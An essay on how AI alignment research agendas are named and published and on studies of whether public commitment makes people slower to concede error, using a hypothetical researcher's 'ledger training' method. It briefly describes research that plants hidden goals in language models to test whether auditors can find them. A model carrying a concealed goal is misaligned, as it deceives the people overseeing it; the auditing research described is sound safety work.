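# Researcher identity, public commitment and named agendas in AI alignment research

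## How alignment agendas are named, published and tied to people

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems, including those more capable than the people who supervise them, act as people intend and avoid causing serious harm. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an analysis of the field's writings, defines it more broadly as the study of how to ensure that AI benefits humans. Some researchers plant a hidden goal in a language model to see whether colleagues can find it, while others prove theorems about idealised agents. Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is, and a decisive test may be years away because many of their methods concern AI systems that do not exist yet.

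Alignment researchers organise their work around research agendas, which are sets of questions, methods and claims that someone proposes to pursue over several years. Many create a named agenda by coining a label for theirs and defending the agenda in a long run of public posts or in a dissertation, until readers know both the agenda and its author by that label. A name helps other people find and discuss the work, but it may also make it harder for the author to say, years later, that the work has failed.

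### What counts as an agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts about 800 links to papers and posts into roughly 70 agendas. For most agendas, it gives an aim, some names and a rough headcount. The headcounts are guesses, since the compilers spent about two hours on each entry.

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety uses the word "agenda" loosely. According to its *Methodology*, work can be grouped into an agenda by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The largest agenda is iterative alignment, the everyday work of adjusting a model by correcting its output. The review estimates that it has more than 500 full-time staff, at most of the big AI companies, and describes it as leaderless. The Learning-Theoretic Agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that would define what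 it means for two of them to be aligned, has three staff. Steven Byrnes is the only person named under Brainlike-AGI Safety, a project to work out how the brain's built-in circuitry produces social instincts and perhaps adapt some of it for AI. Other agendas fall in between. The review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), which covers the use of simple tools to read a model's internal workings for practical safety purposes, lists ten names and an estimated 30 to 60 staff, so it would be hard to hold any one person responsible if the work disappointed.

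The compilers describe the 2025 list as "less charisma-based and more about solution type" than its predecessor, which suggests that leading personalities had shaped the older categories. They also keep a "Graveyard" of inactive agendas. A label can end up there after a concession, in which its author publicly states that a claim was wrong or that the agenda fell short. It can also end up there after a pivot, in which the author changes what they work on, whether or not they address the old claims. Or the work may continue after a quiet renaming, in which the author gives changed work a new label, or an old label a new meaning, without saying what failed.

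### Publishing on a forum first

Much of this research appears on two websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, before, or instead of, appearing in a journal. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, started it in 2009 with a series of daily blog posts as its initial content. The team that now runs LessWrong later built the AI Alignment Forum for specialists. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry dates the test version to 10 July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October 2018.

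The Alignment Forum team wrote in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) that journals or conferences might once have been the best way to get researchers talking, but that a forum with immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality" looked more promising for a young field. They hoped it would become "the archive and library of the field". By 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. Only 50 to 100 people were full members, who could post without review and promote other people's work from LessWrong to the forum. Everyone else's submissions waited up to three days for a decision. Every Alignment Forum post also appears automatically on LessWrong, which has a much wider readership.

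Researchers publish longer programmes as sequences, which are sets of posts that an author arranges in order. Any LessWrong member can make one, and the *LessWrong FAQ* (2019) explains that the form lets an author build towards a larger point than would fit in a single post. In 2021 the Alignment Forum recommended four sequences to newcomers and listed each with its author and affiliation. One was "Iterated Amplification by Paul Christiano of ARC" (the Alignment Research Center), about a proposal for supervising a strong AI system by breaking its tasks into pieces that people and weaker systems can check. A reader later complained in a comment that "Paul's work now extends far beyond IDA", the usual abbreviation for that proposal, but the page kept recommending the older programme to beginners under Christiano's name.

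LessWrong readers vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma for both the text and its author. An upvote means that the voter wants to see more of the same, not necessarily that they think the text is correct. In 2022 LessWrong began experimenting with a separate agreement vote on comments. Votes from users with more karma carry more weight. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate karma score. Hovering over a username on LessWrong shows that person's total karma.

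LessWrong keeps a lasting record of what its users write. Each user's page collects everything they have posted, and readers can sort it by date or score. Moderators also pick about three posts a week and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Authors can edit their posts and, with enough karma, delete comments beneath them, but users judge old posts in an annual review. One reviewer gave John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), an essay arguing that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, a score of minus four, and another gave it plus four. A researcher with a ten-year posting history has therefore made many public commitments, meaning visible statements of their views that others can later hold against them.

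Publishing quickly can mean less review. Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, who are setting up a peer-reviewed alignment journal, argue in *An Alignment Journal* (2026) that forums generally avoid the failings of academic venues but do not certify quality, and that hype can pull attention away from work that needs review. In their plans for the Alignment Journal, they add that work outside the most popular posts often gets no deep expert scrutiny. A mistaken claim in an obscure sequence of posts may stand for years because hardly anyone except its author knows enough to withdraw it.

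Besides posting on forums, researchers publish a good deal of experimental work at machine learning conferences, and companies have their own blogs. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduced one such blog as a "lab notebook" for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. In 2026, the new journal began inviting selected authors to submit. Its editors will decline essays that set out an agenda without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, so agendas will probably continue to appear first on forums.

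### What a failed test puts at stake

A researcher may stick with an agenda after bad news for at least four reasons: the money and time already spent, belief in the hypothesis, a self-image built on it, and a reputation built on it. Onlookers tend to call it stubbornness whatever the reason. A hypothetical case helps to distinguish the four.

Suppose Nadia Brandt has spent three years and a $400,000 grant on ledger training, her name for a method that trains a language model to write a running account of its reasons. She hypothesizes that the account will expose any hidden goal the model has, and she has argued for this in a sequence of fourteen posts. Then another group plants hidden goals in 20 of 40 models and asks auditors to identify those 20. Auditors who can read the ledgers do no better than those who can't.

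Brandt can't recover the three years and the $400,000 whatever she does next, and treating them by themselves as a reason to continue is the sunk-cost fallacy. But they left her with working code and an assistant who knows it, so another year of ledger training would cost less than a year of something new.

Brandt may also still think she is right, and with some justification. Say she gave her hypothesis a 70 per cent chance before the test. She expected a test like this to succeed 80 per cent of the time if the hypothesis was true and 20 per cent of the time if it was false. By Bayes' rule, the failure should bring her down to

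(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37.

Even after such a steep fall, another year's work could be sensible. Pursuit means working on a hypothesis, which does not require believing it, and a better than one in three chance of a useful safety method might well justify the year. But if Brandt ends up at 60 per cent because she badly wants ledger training to work, the cause is attachment, an emotional stake in the hypothesis being true that goes beyond what the evidence warrants.

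For three years Brandt has also seen herself as the person who found out how to make models explain themselves. A researcher identity is the part of a researcher's self-image that rests on holding a view or doing a kind of work. Losing it would hurt Brandt even if she had published everything under a pseudonym and nobody could connect her with the result. The identity can also outlast the belief. She might privately put ledger training at 10 per cent and still feel that without it she would not know what sort of researcher she was.

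Her reputation, by contrast, depends on other people. Organisers invite her to speak about ledger training, students apply to work with her because of it, and one funder knows her only for that. She could lose all of this by making a concession, even if she had stopped caring about the method long ago. A concession could also raise her standing, if her readers admire candour.

Any of the four motives could lead Brandt to publish the same post announcing another year of ledger training, so an observer couldn't tell from the post alone which one she had. Her response to a change in circumstances might reveal it. Funding for a new project, including the cost of starting again, would appeal to her if the expense of switching was holding her back. A second, better test would move her if she sincerely believed in the agenda. The chance to retract anonymously would protect her reputation but do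 little for her self-image. If she called the next version "structured disclosure" and left out the failed test, that would be a quiet renaming, but it still wouldn't show her motive.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about named agendas comes down to a short argument:

1. A coined name and a public series tie an idea to a person.
2. The tie raises the personal cost of conceding failure, inwardly and in reputation.
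3. The cost delays concessions or disguises them.
4. The delay harms the field.

Public sources provide evidence of the tie between names, series and people. One can count how often writers mention an agenda together with its author, and compare named agendas with similar work that has no label. Biographies also provide evidence. When the Alignment Journal introduced its boards, it presented Kosoy as leader of the learning-theoretic agenda and co-originator of infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework for reasoning when none of one's hypotheses is exactly true. Christiano's entry mentions iterated amplification. Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor on the same senior editorial board as Kosoy, is listed under ordinary headings such as reinforcement learning. It would count against the premise if labels lost their association with whoever coined them as more people took up the work.

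Evidence on how hard people find it to concede that they were wrong has to come mostly from experiments. Researchers can have some participants state a view in public and others keep theirs private, then give everyone the same evidence against it. If the public group changes its view less, that would be a sign of consistency pressure, the pull to keep one's present view in line with what one said or did before. Measuring how a concession affects a scientist's reputation requires records of how colleagues, funders and employers treat scientists who admit an error, compared with scientists whose errors someone else exposes. Few studies of either kind will have alignment researchers as their subjects, and applying results about laboratory students or biologists to alignment researchers requires further argument.

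Showing that an author delayed admitting failure requires knowing when they had good enough evidence of it and when they said so. It also requires a comparison with people who saw the same evidence but had no reputation at stake, since otherwise a slow concession may just reflect honest belief. Showing that an author disguised the failure requires comparing their old claims with their new ones to see what has been dropped.

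Wentworth also gives two explanations of persistence that don't require a researcher to have coined a term or have a reputation to protect. In the first, a newcomer called Alice works on a hard problem, how to get a model to reveal what it knows, and leaves after a few months because she is getting nowhere. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. He gets small, tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not their problems are the important ones. In the second, a researcher glimpses the hard core of a problem, sees no way to start within a few seconds, flinches, and goes back to easier work, then justifies the choice afterwards. Critical comments on the essay include a complaint about "armchair psychologizing" and an argument that much of what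 Wentworth describes is correct prioritisation of tractable work. The complaint is equally fair against anyone who claims, without further evidence, that a particular researcher persisted out of pride.

The harm to the field depends partly on how many people joined or stayed after the evidence was in, what they cost, and what they would have done instead. If an agenda with three staff is abandoned a year late, the delay uses up three person-years of work, plus whatever time readers and newcomers put in. With 500 staff, it uses up 500 person-years, although an agenda that size seldom depends on one person's word. Any estimate of the harm also has to allow for the possible benefits of persistence. A hypothesis that fails an early test is sometimes right, and if everyone drops it at once, nobody finds out. So the last premise needs evidence on how long a research community benefits when someone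 persists, as well as on the harm this does.

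## Does stating a view in public make it harder to give up?

A researcher who has defended an agenda in public may find it hard to concede that it failed, either because colleagues will think less of them or because they have trouble changing their own mind. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied the second possibility by having people, usually students, commit to a judgement and then giving them a reason to change it. People who have written down an answer are generally less willing to change it. It is less clear how much an audience adds to this effect, and whether sticking to the answer is a mistake. Some of the best-known evidence has also been discredited in the last few years.

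### Judging lines

The psychologists Deutsch and Gerard reported the classic experiment in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). They borrowed a task from Solomon Asch in which a student picks which of three lines is the same length as another line. The right answer is easy to see, but before the student answers, other people in the room, who are secretly working for the experimenter, sometimes all name the same wrong line.

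Deutsch and Gerard tested 101 students on versions of this task. Each student made 36 judgements, half with the lines in view and half from memory a few seconds after the lines disappeared. On 24 of the 36, everyone else gave the same wrong answer. In the face-to-face version, three accomplices spoke their answers aloud. In the anonymous version, the students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, and they believed that lights on a panel showed the other students' choices.

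Some students wrote down their own answer before they learned anyone else's. One group used a Magic Pad, a child's writing pad that goes blank when the user lifts its plastic cover. They wiped it after every judgement, and the experimenters convinced them that nobody else would ever know what they had written. Another group used a sheet of paper, which they left unsigned and threw away after 18 judgements. A third group signed their sheets and knew they would have to hand them in. Deutsch and Gerard counted how often each student went along with the others' mistake. The averages, out of a possible 24, were as follows.

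| What the student wrote first | Errors, anonymous | Errors, face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| An answer on an erasable pad | 3.90 | not run |
| An answer on an unsigned sheet, later thrown away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| An answer on a signed sheet, handed in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

The erasable pad gives the most direct evidence of what happens in a person's mind. Nobody would see those notes, yet the students who made them went along with the others about two fewer times than students who wrote nothing, a little under half the reduction that a signed sheet produced. The result is modest and comes from eleven students, and it is significant at the 5 per cent level on a one-sided test.

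Students who signed their sheets and handed them in were no more steadfast than students who threw theirs away. Face to face, they made more errors in total, a difference significant at the 1 per cent level. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that the students with unsigned sheets felt as if others could see their answers, and so had in effect committed themselves publicly too. That may be right, but students with sheets could also see all their earlier answers, whereas the pad was blank again after each trial. Permanence could therefore explain the gap between students with sheets and students with pads as well as publicity could. Forum posts combine the two, since they are both visible and lasting.

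None of this shows that commitment makes people resist good evidence, because on the critical trials the majority was always wrong and the student could usually see that. Standing firm was the correct response, which is why Deutsch and Gerard welcomed the result. They concluded that social pressure can be used to "buttress as well as to undermine individual integrity".

They distinguished two ways in which other people's answers might sway a student: normative influence, where the student wants to meet the others' expectations, and informational influence, where the student treats their answers as evidence about the line. Both probably affected the students. Even behind partitions, students who wrote nothing made almost six errors, while Asch's students made well under one on average when they judged alone. So the committed students were discounting testimony as well as defying a group. But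 the testimony was false, and they had better evidence in front of them, whereas a researcher who sticks to a published claim after a sound experiment has gone against it is rejecting good evidence.

Two further results complicate the idea that commitment protects a person's own opinion. Students who started with the memory series, where it was easier to give in, made more errors over the whole session than those who started with the lines in view (5.71 against 4.12). Having yielded once seemed to make them readier to yield again, which suggests that consistency may tie people to a group's view as firmly as to their own. When Deutsch and Gerard offered theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, anonymous students who had not written down an answer made 12.47 errors on average, about twice as many as students who did not belong to a group. Every error counted against the group, but seven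 of the fifteen still mentioned feeling obliged to the other members. A researcher in a team built around one agenda may feel a similar obligation to the team's shared claims, whoever first wrote them down.

### Expecting to justify a view

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) argued that the effect of accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's opinions, depends on what people know about their audience and whether they have already taken a position. People who have not taken a position simply drift towards the audience's view if they know it. If they don't know it, they think harder and look for holes in their own reasoning. People who have already taken a position put most of their effort into defending it, which the paper calls defensive bolstering.

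To test this, they asked 325 people about four controversial policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. They told some participants that their answers were confidential and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. They told the rest to expect a taped discussion in which they would have to justify their opinions to another participant. Depending on the condition, that person was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Some participants wrote down their private thoughts about the policies before rating the policies, and others did so afterwards.

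The researchers then scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale that starts at 1. A participant who called capital punishment barbaric and couldn't understand why anyone found the question difficult scored 1. Another scored 5 for weighing the victims' point of view against the criminals', then supporting execution only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was beyond doubt. Tetlock and colleagues expected people who had already given their ratings to write simpler, more one-sided thoughts, and expected the difference to be larger among people who would have to defend their ratings. The results supported these predictions and the ones about people who had not yet committed themselves.

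If the same holds for researchers, timing matters a lot. They may be most self-critical while drafting a first post for readers whose opinions they don't know, and the same readers may make them defensive a month later. But the experiment gave participants no new evidence, and it measured how they thought about a position, not whether they could be talked out of it. A one-sided list of thoughts may also be sensible preparation, since someone who has just come out against the death penalty and must soon defend that view on tape has a good reason to write down arguments for it.

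People can also defend a position in public without believing it. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's opinion and return to their own once the audience has gone. He added that people sometimes shift without being aware of it.

Other studies of accountability have had mixed results, much as Tetlock's account would predict. The National Academies list some in which accountability led people to take evidence against their hypothesis more seriously, and others in which it made them more defensive and more willing to keep investing in something that was failing. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, which Tetlock and colleagues cite, decision-makers were most likely to commit more resources to a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board of directors. Their situation was fairly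 close to that of a researcher on a short grant.

### An early estimate and later information

Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann, two economists at the University of Bonn, ran an experiment in which the new information was worth using. In *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), they showed 54 people a bowl of 3,000 peas and paid them up to €10 for estimating how many it held. In one group, 28 people wrote down an estimate, raised a hand and waited for the experimenter to come and record it. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing.

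Everyone then received a sheet of paper saying that the average of many people's estimates is often close to the truth, and that an earlier group, paid in the same way, had averaged 2,615. Nobody had known they would get this information. People who had already given an estimate could revise it, and only the final figure affected their pay.

For 23 of the 28 people with a first estimate, 2,615 was at least as close to the truth as their own number, but many of them hardly changed their estimates. About 28 per cent of this group finished within 300 of 2,615, compared with 54 per cent of those who had written nothing first. On average, their final estimates were 464 peas further from 2,615 and 512 further from the correct answer than the other group's, so committing early cost them money. With so few people, the statistics are somewhat fragile. The difference in distance from 2,615 had a p-value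 just under 0.07 on one test and under 0.02 on another.

A rough calculation shows how far a participant ought to have moved. Suppose someone first guessed 1,000 and took the earlier group to have had 20 members, each about as good at the task as they were, with independent errors that tended to cancel out. They should then give their own guess the same weight as each of the other 20:

(1,000 + 20 × 2,615) / 21 ≈ 2,538.

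The earlier group had 61 members, which would justify moving even further, but the sheet didn't include this number. Holding on to a first guess was therefore an error here, unlike in the experiment with the lines.

A wish to be consistent may not be the whole explanation. People who only looked at the bowl may never have settled on a number, and a vague impression should be easier to change than a definite answer. Falk and Zimmermann consider whether writing an estimate down made people try harder and so trust their own judgement more. They argue against this because extra effort should have improved the final estimates, but they were worse.

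Falk and Zimmermann's *Information Processing and Commitment* (2018) again reports that writing down an initial estimate makes people's final beliefs less accurate. After examining the sources of the effect, they attribute it to "an internal desire to act consistently". Their 2011 paper had put more weight on wanting to look consistent to other people. This matters for alignment researchers because an internal desire would remain even if their readers fully forgave them for changing their minds.

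A casual answer can have an effect too. In another of the 2011 experiments, 32 people filled in a survey that asked, among other things, how much of a hypothetical €15 they would give to charity. They said €4.27 on average. When they were given a real €15 a few minutes later, they donated €5.38, while people who had never seen the question donated €7.63. About two thirds of those who had answered gave exactly the amount they had named, though nobody had argued with them or reminded them of their answer.

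Writing something down beforehand can also make people more willing to change their minds. Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, a psychology dissertation at the University of Virginia, asked people to predict their scores on a difficult anagram task, some before doing it and some afterwards. Those who committed themselves beforehand made less accurate predictions and revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. In a final study, people committed themselves to an evaluation of new scientific studies before seeing the results. Their initial beliefs then no longer affected how they judged the evidence, and they updated their beliefs more.

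The difference probably comes from what people committed themselves to. Falk and Zimmermann's participants had given an answer, and the new information made it look wrong. Ebersole's participants had made a prediction that the task would prove right or wrong. People who "predicted" their score afterward could adjust the prediction to match it and never notice that they had expected to do better.

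Nadia Brandt, the imaginary inventor of ledger training, could have declared in her fourteen posts that written accounts expose a model's hidden goals, which would have given her a position to defend. She could also have predicted that auditors with access to the ledgers would find at least 15 of the 20 doctored models, which would have made the failure hard for her to miss. The experiments therefore don't support a general rule that public statements make people less willing to change their minds.

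### Dissonance, self-perception and a failed replication

Psychologists have long disagreed about why making a statement affects what the speaker believes. According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people find it unpleasant to hold contradictory thoughts, and they relieve the discomfort by changing whichever thought they can change most easily. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell someone else that a tedious task had been interesting. Students who received $20 still thought it tedious, but those who received $1 were more likely to report later that they had found it interesting. On Festinger's account, the students paid $1 lacked the excuse for lying that $20 provided, so they eased their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said.

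Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the same result without assuming that the students felt any discomfort. Bem argued that people often infer their own attitudes from what they do, as an onlooker would. A student who remembers praising the task for only a dollar concludes that they must have liked it.

If the dissonance account is right, Brandt is distressed that her failed test conflicts with her fourteen posts, and she is relieved to find any flaw in the test. Under the self-perception account, she feels no such conflict and infers from her posts that she is someone who believes in ledger training. This second account seems less plausible for a researcher who remembers in detail why she held the view than for a student with no firm opinion about a dull task.

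Much of the experimental evidence for dissonance theory came from induced compliance, a procedure in which people argue for something they oppose. Typically, students write an essay in favour of an unpopular policy. Researchers tell some of them that taking part is voluntary and simply instruct the others to write. The theory predicts that the volunteers will come to like the policy more, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote. In a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, thirty students wrote essays about a campus alcohol ban, ten in each condition. The effect was 2.4 standard deviations, whereas reviews that pooled many such studies put the typical effect between 0.5 and 0.8.

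Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a version of Croyle and Cooper's experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Some participants chose to write an essay against their own opinion, some were told to write one, and some chose to write about a neutral topic. Having a choice made no significant difference to people's attitudes, but both groups who wrote against their own opinion ended up with different attitudes from those who wrote the neutral essay.

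So arguing for a position probably does change what people think of it, but perhaps not for the reason Festinger gave. They may persuade themselves by thinking up arguments, or infer their attitude from what they have written. Vaidis told the Association for Psychological Science that the results "call into question" whether the procedure provides robust evidence for dissonance, which is a narrower claim than saying the theory is false. Nothing in this large experiment suggests that alignment researchers come to hold a view more firmly when they volunteer it on a forum than when they write it up because a funder asked.

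The theory's best-known story is also no longer good evidence for it. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, who had predicted that a great flood would come in December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers. According to the book, when no flood came, the group kept its beliefs and began to seek converts. Writers have used the episode ever since to explain why people become more committed to a belief after it fails publicly.

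Thomas Kelly drew on newly unsealed papers from the study to argue, in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), that nearly the reverse had happened. The group sought converts before the date of the flood. Afterwards Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered in the events they were meant to observe, and that Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. Even an accurate account of one small group would have shown little about people in general. On Kelly's account, people who had committed themselves very publicly gave up their belief fairly soon after it failed.

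The experiments on lines, policies and peas don't depend on either of these. In each, researchers compared people who had committed themselves with people who had not, and found that the committed people held on to their positions more firmly or argued more one-sidedly. The weakness of the line and pea experiments is their small samples. Deutsch and Gerard had 11 to 13 students in most of their conditions, and Falk and Zimmermann had fewer than 30. Croyle and Cooper's result looked at least as strong, but it shrank when the experiment was repeated with nearly 5,000 people, so the others may well shrink too.

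### How the idea reached alignment researchers

Readers of LessWrong learned of these experiments early. In *Cached Selves*, posted there in March 2009, Salamon and Rayhawk warned that almost anything a person says without obvious outside pressure can change their self-image, and that they are then liable to keep believing what they said. They applied this to people like themselves, writing that someone working for a cause who says things to engage newcomers or befriend donors may find their own beliefs moving towards what those allies want to hear. Anna Salamon later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning.

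They supported this with Festinger and Carlsmith's one-dollar lie and several studies by Jonathan Freedman. In one of these, Freedman and Scott Fraser sent people door to door asking homeowners to put up a large, ugly road-safety sign in their gardens. Only 19 per cent agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had accepted a tiny version of the sign two weeks before and nearly half of those who had signed a petition about keeping America beautiful. A reader asked in the comments whether the houses were close together, since neighbours might have talked each other into it. Another wondered whether people had just got used to saying yes to strangers at the door, which would have little to do with their beliefs.

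In 2021 one of the authors added a note at the top of the post, writing that most priming studies had probably failed to replicate, but that they had not looked into it in depth. Priming means influencing people's behaviour with something they have just seen or heard, usually without their noticing. *Cached Selves* built on an earlier LessWrong post about priming, but the studies that Salamon and Rayhawk describe at length are about commitment, so the failed priming replications do not directly undermine them. The 2024 replication is more relevant to them, because it tested induced compliance, and the one-dollar lie is an early example of that.

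The author adds in the note that they still use many of the habits the post suggests for resisting the effect, and that these habits seem useful. This may accurately reflect their experience, or it may be a small example of someone staying consistent with an old post.

The programmer and investor Paul Graham published a short essay called *Keep Your Identity Small* a month before *Cached Selves*. Graham argues that debates about politics and religion seldom get anywhere because people can't think clearly about a question once their answer has become part of who they are. He recommends adopting as few labels as possible, but allows that "scientist" may be worth keeping, since it doesn't commit anyone to a particular belief. By the same reasoning, "alignment researcher" is a fairly safe label, while "the ledger training person" is not, because it ties someone to a particular agenda.

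Graham cites no experiments, and the ones above support his claim only indirectly. The participants who stuck to their estimates of the number of peas had presumably not built an identity around them. Their behaviour shows that people can become attached to an answer within minutes, which makes it harder to attribute a researcher's persistence to identity without further evidence.

### From students to researchers

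Few studies follow experts who have put their names to unusual views and then turned out to be wrong. *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?* examines forecasts by analysts whom brokerage firms employ to predict companies' earnings. When an analyst's quarterly forecast is far from the consensus and the company's results prove it wrong, the analyst revises the full-year forecast less in the direction of the surprise than an analyst who had stayed near the consensus. On average, this makes the later forecasts less accurate. If these analysts had known something their rivals didn't, holding out should have improved their forecasts.

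The analysts' position is closer to that of an alignment researcher with a named agenda than any laboratory subject's is. They were professionals, their forecasts were on record, and the views they held on to were distinctive. But they weren't randomly assigned to make unusual forecasts. Stubborn or overconfident people may be more likely both to depart from the consensus and to ignore bad news. If so, the analysts' character would explain more of their persistence than having made the forecasts does. The same explanation could apply to people who coin a name for an agenda and spend five years defending it.

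A researcher's commitment also differs from a student's in ways that could make it stronger or weaker. The student gives one answer, in a session of less than an hour, about something unimportant to them, while the researcher repeats a claim for years, answers objections to it, and may hire people based on it. If writing one essay shifts people's attitudes, writing fifty might shift them much further, though no one has run an experiment that long. But the researcher has reasons for the claim and knows which of them a new result affects. They also work among people who have read *Cached Selves* and who may make a point of changing their minds in public. Salamon and Rayhawk wondered whether LessWrong readers were less prone to consistency effects than other people, and remarked that someone could test it.

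The greatest difference may be in the evidence. The bowl held 3,000 peas, and a company reports its earnings every quarter, so an experimenter can measure how far each person's answer was from the truth. An alignment researcher may wait years for a result that clearly counts against an agenda, and even then colleagues may disagree about how much it counts. So even a researcher who felt no pressure to be consistent could reasonably hold the same view for a long time.

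## When a reputation for competence rewards standing firm

A researcher who feels no need to stay consistent may still have a reason not to concede. Colleagues, funders and employers can't see skill directly, so they infer it from what the researcher does, including changes of mind. If they take a change of mind to mean that the original work was poor, conceding lowers the researcher's standing, even if nobody is vain or irrational. Economists study such situations with signalling models, in which people know more about their own ability than their audience does and act partly to influence what the audience concludes.

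### Bold at first, cautious later

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who decides in each period how much to invest in a project. Before each decision, the manager privately receives a new estimate of the project's value, and a talented manager's estimates are more accurate. Outsiders judge the manager's talent from the investments, and the manager cares about that judgement as well as profits.

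At first, talented managers have good reason to depart far from what everyone expected, because their information is good. Other managers want to look like them, so they all exaggerate what they have learned. Later, a talented manager should already be near the right answer. A large change then suggests that the earlier estimates were bad, so managers respond too little to new information.

A small calculation shows why the same behaviour changes its meaning. Suppose projects' true values have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. A talented manager's estimates have an error variance of 0.25, and a less talented manager's have an error variance of 4. If an honest manager's error variance is v, their best guess after n estimates has variance n / (n + v). The typical size of each revision is the square root of the increase in that variance.

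| Revision | Talented manager | Less talented manager |
|---|---|---|
| First | √0.800 ≈ 0.89 | √0.200 ≈ 0.45 |
| Second | √(0.889 − 0.800) ≈ 0.30 | √(0.333 − 0.200) ≈ 0.37 |
| Third | √(0.923 − 0.889) ≈ 0.18 | √(0.429 − 0.333) ≈ 0.31 |

A big first move suggests talent, but a big second or third one suggests a lack of it. Valsecchi (2008) explains in *Learning from Experts*, a survey of such models, that the later caution looks like the sunk-cost fallacy and occurs only if each new observation adds sufficiently less than the one before. Prendergast and Stole compare their results with cognitive dissonance theory, which predicts a similar reluctance to change course.

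A newcomer who announces a sweeping agenda and then barely changes it for ten years would fit the model well, but the agenda may also have lasted because the idea was good from the start.

### Consistency as evidence of skill

Falk and Zimmermann (2017), who also ran the experiment with the bowl of peas, argue in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* that skilled people are more consistent, that others therefore value consistency, and that this leads people to act consistently.

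Falk and Zimmermann had set out a version of the model in their 2011 paper. A person chooses twice, in public, between red and blue. Strong people know which one is right for them. Everyone else has to rely on a hint before each choice, and the second hint is at least as reliable as the first. The audience sees the choices but not which one was right. Since strong people never switch, anyone who does switch must be one of the others. A person whose second hint contradicts the first will do better to repeat their original choice, if others in the same position do so too, when

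α × β ≥ 1 − 2l

Here α is the share of strong people, β is how much the person cares about seeming strong compared with choosing correctly, and l is the probability they now give to their first choice being right. If half of people are strong and l is 0.3, the condition holds when β is at least 0.8, so someone who thinks they were probably wrong will stand firm even if they care slightly less about seeming strong than about choosing correctly.

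They tested the idea by asking 64 people to estimate how often the letter "e" appeared in a text of 1,966 letters, and then in a second text. These estimators knew that both texts contained the same number of "e"s, but not that it was 233. Another 32 people each chose between two of the estimators for a third task and earned more if their choice did well. The choosers knew only how far apart each estimator's two answers had been. Estimators earned €10 for being chosen.

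Three quarters of the choosers picked the more consistent person. The estimators apparently expected this, since their two answers differed by 17.3 on average, compared with 53.8 in a control group of 72 people who did the same two tasks without competing to be chosen. In the control group, people whose answers were further apart also made larger errors (a correlation of 0.43), so consistency was a reasonable sign of skill. That relationship disappeared among the people competing to be chosen, because the less able could be as consistent as anyone else when consistency was rewarded.

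The experiment shows that audiences reward consistency when they have little other information. But the only new evidence the estimators received was the second text. They got no feedback on their first answer, so they had no clear sign that it was wrong and could give roughly the same number twice. The choosers also never saw how wrong anyone was, and they might have judged a consistent estimator differently if they had.

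### Visible and hidden failure

An example can show how much depends on what the audience sees. Suppose there are 200 researchers, 100 of them skilled, and each has one idea to defend. Skilled researchers back a right idea 90 per cent of the time, and the others 60 per cent. Among those who are wrong, 90 per cent of the skilled researchers and 30 per cent of the others notice and say so, while nobody who is right retracts their idea.

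| | Skilled | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 60 |
| Wrong, and concedes | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong, and stays silent | 1 | 28 |

Suppose the audience knows these rates but can't tell who is skilled. When someone concedes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that they are skilled as

(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.045 / 0.105 ≈ 43 per cent,

which is the same as 9 out of 21. If the audience can see that an idea has failed and its author says nothing, the probability is

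(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.005 / 0.145 ≈ 3 per cent,

or 1 out of 29. If the audience can't see the failure, the silent author looks just like the people who have nothing to concede. The chance of being right or silently wrong is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 for a skilled researcher and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 for anyone else, so the probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.91) / (0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.88) = 0.455 / 0.895 ≈ 51 per cent.

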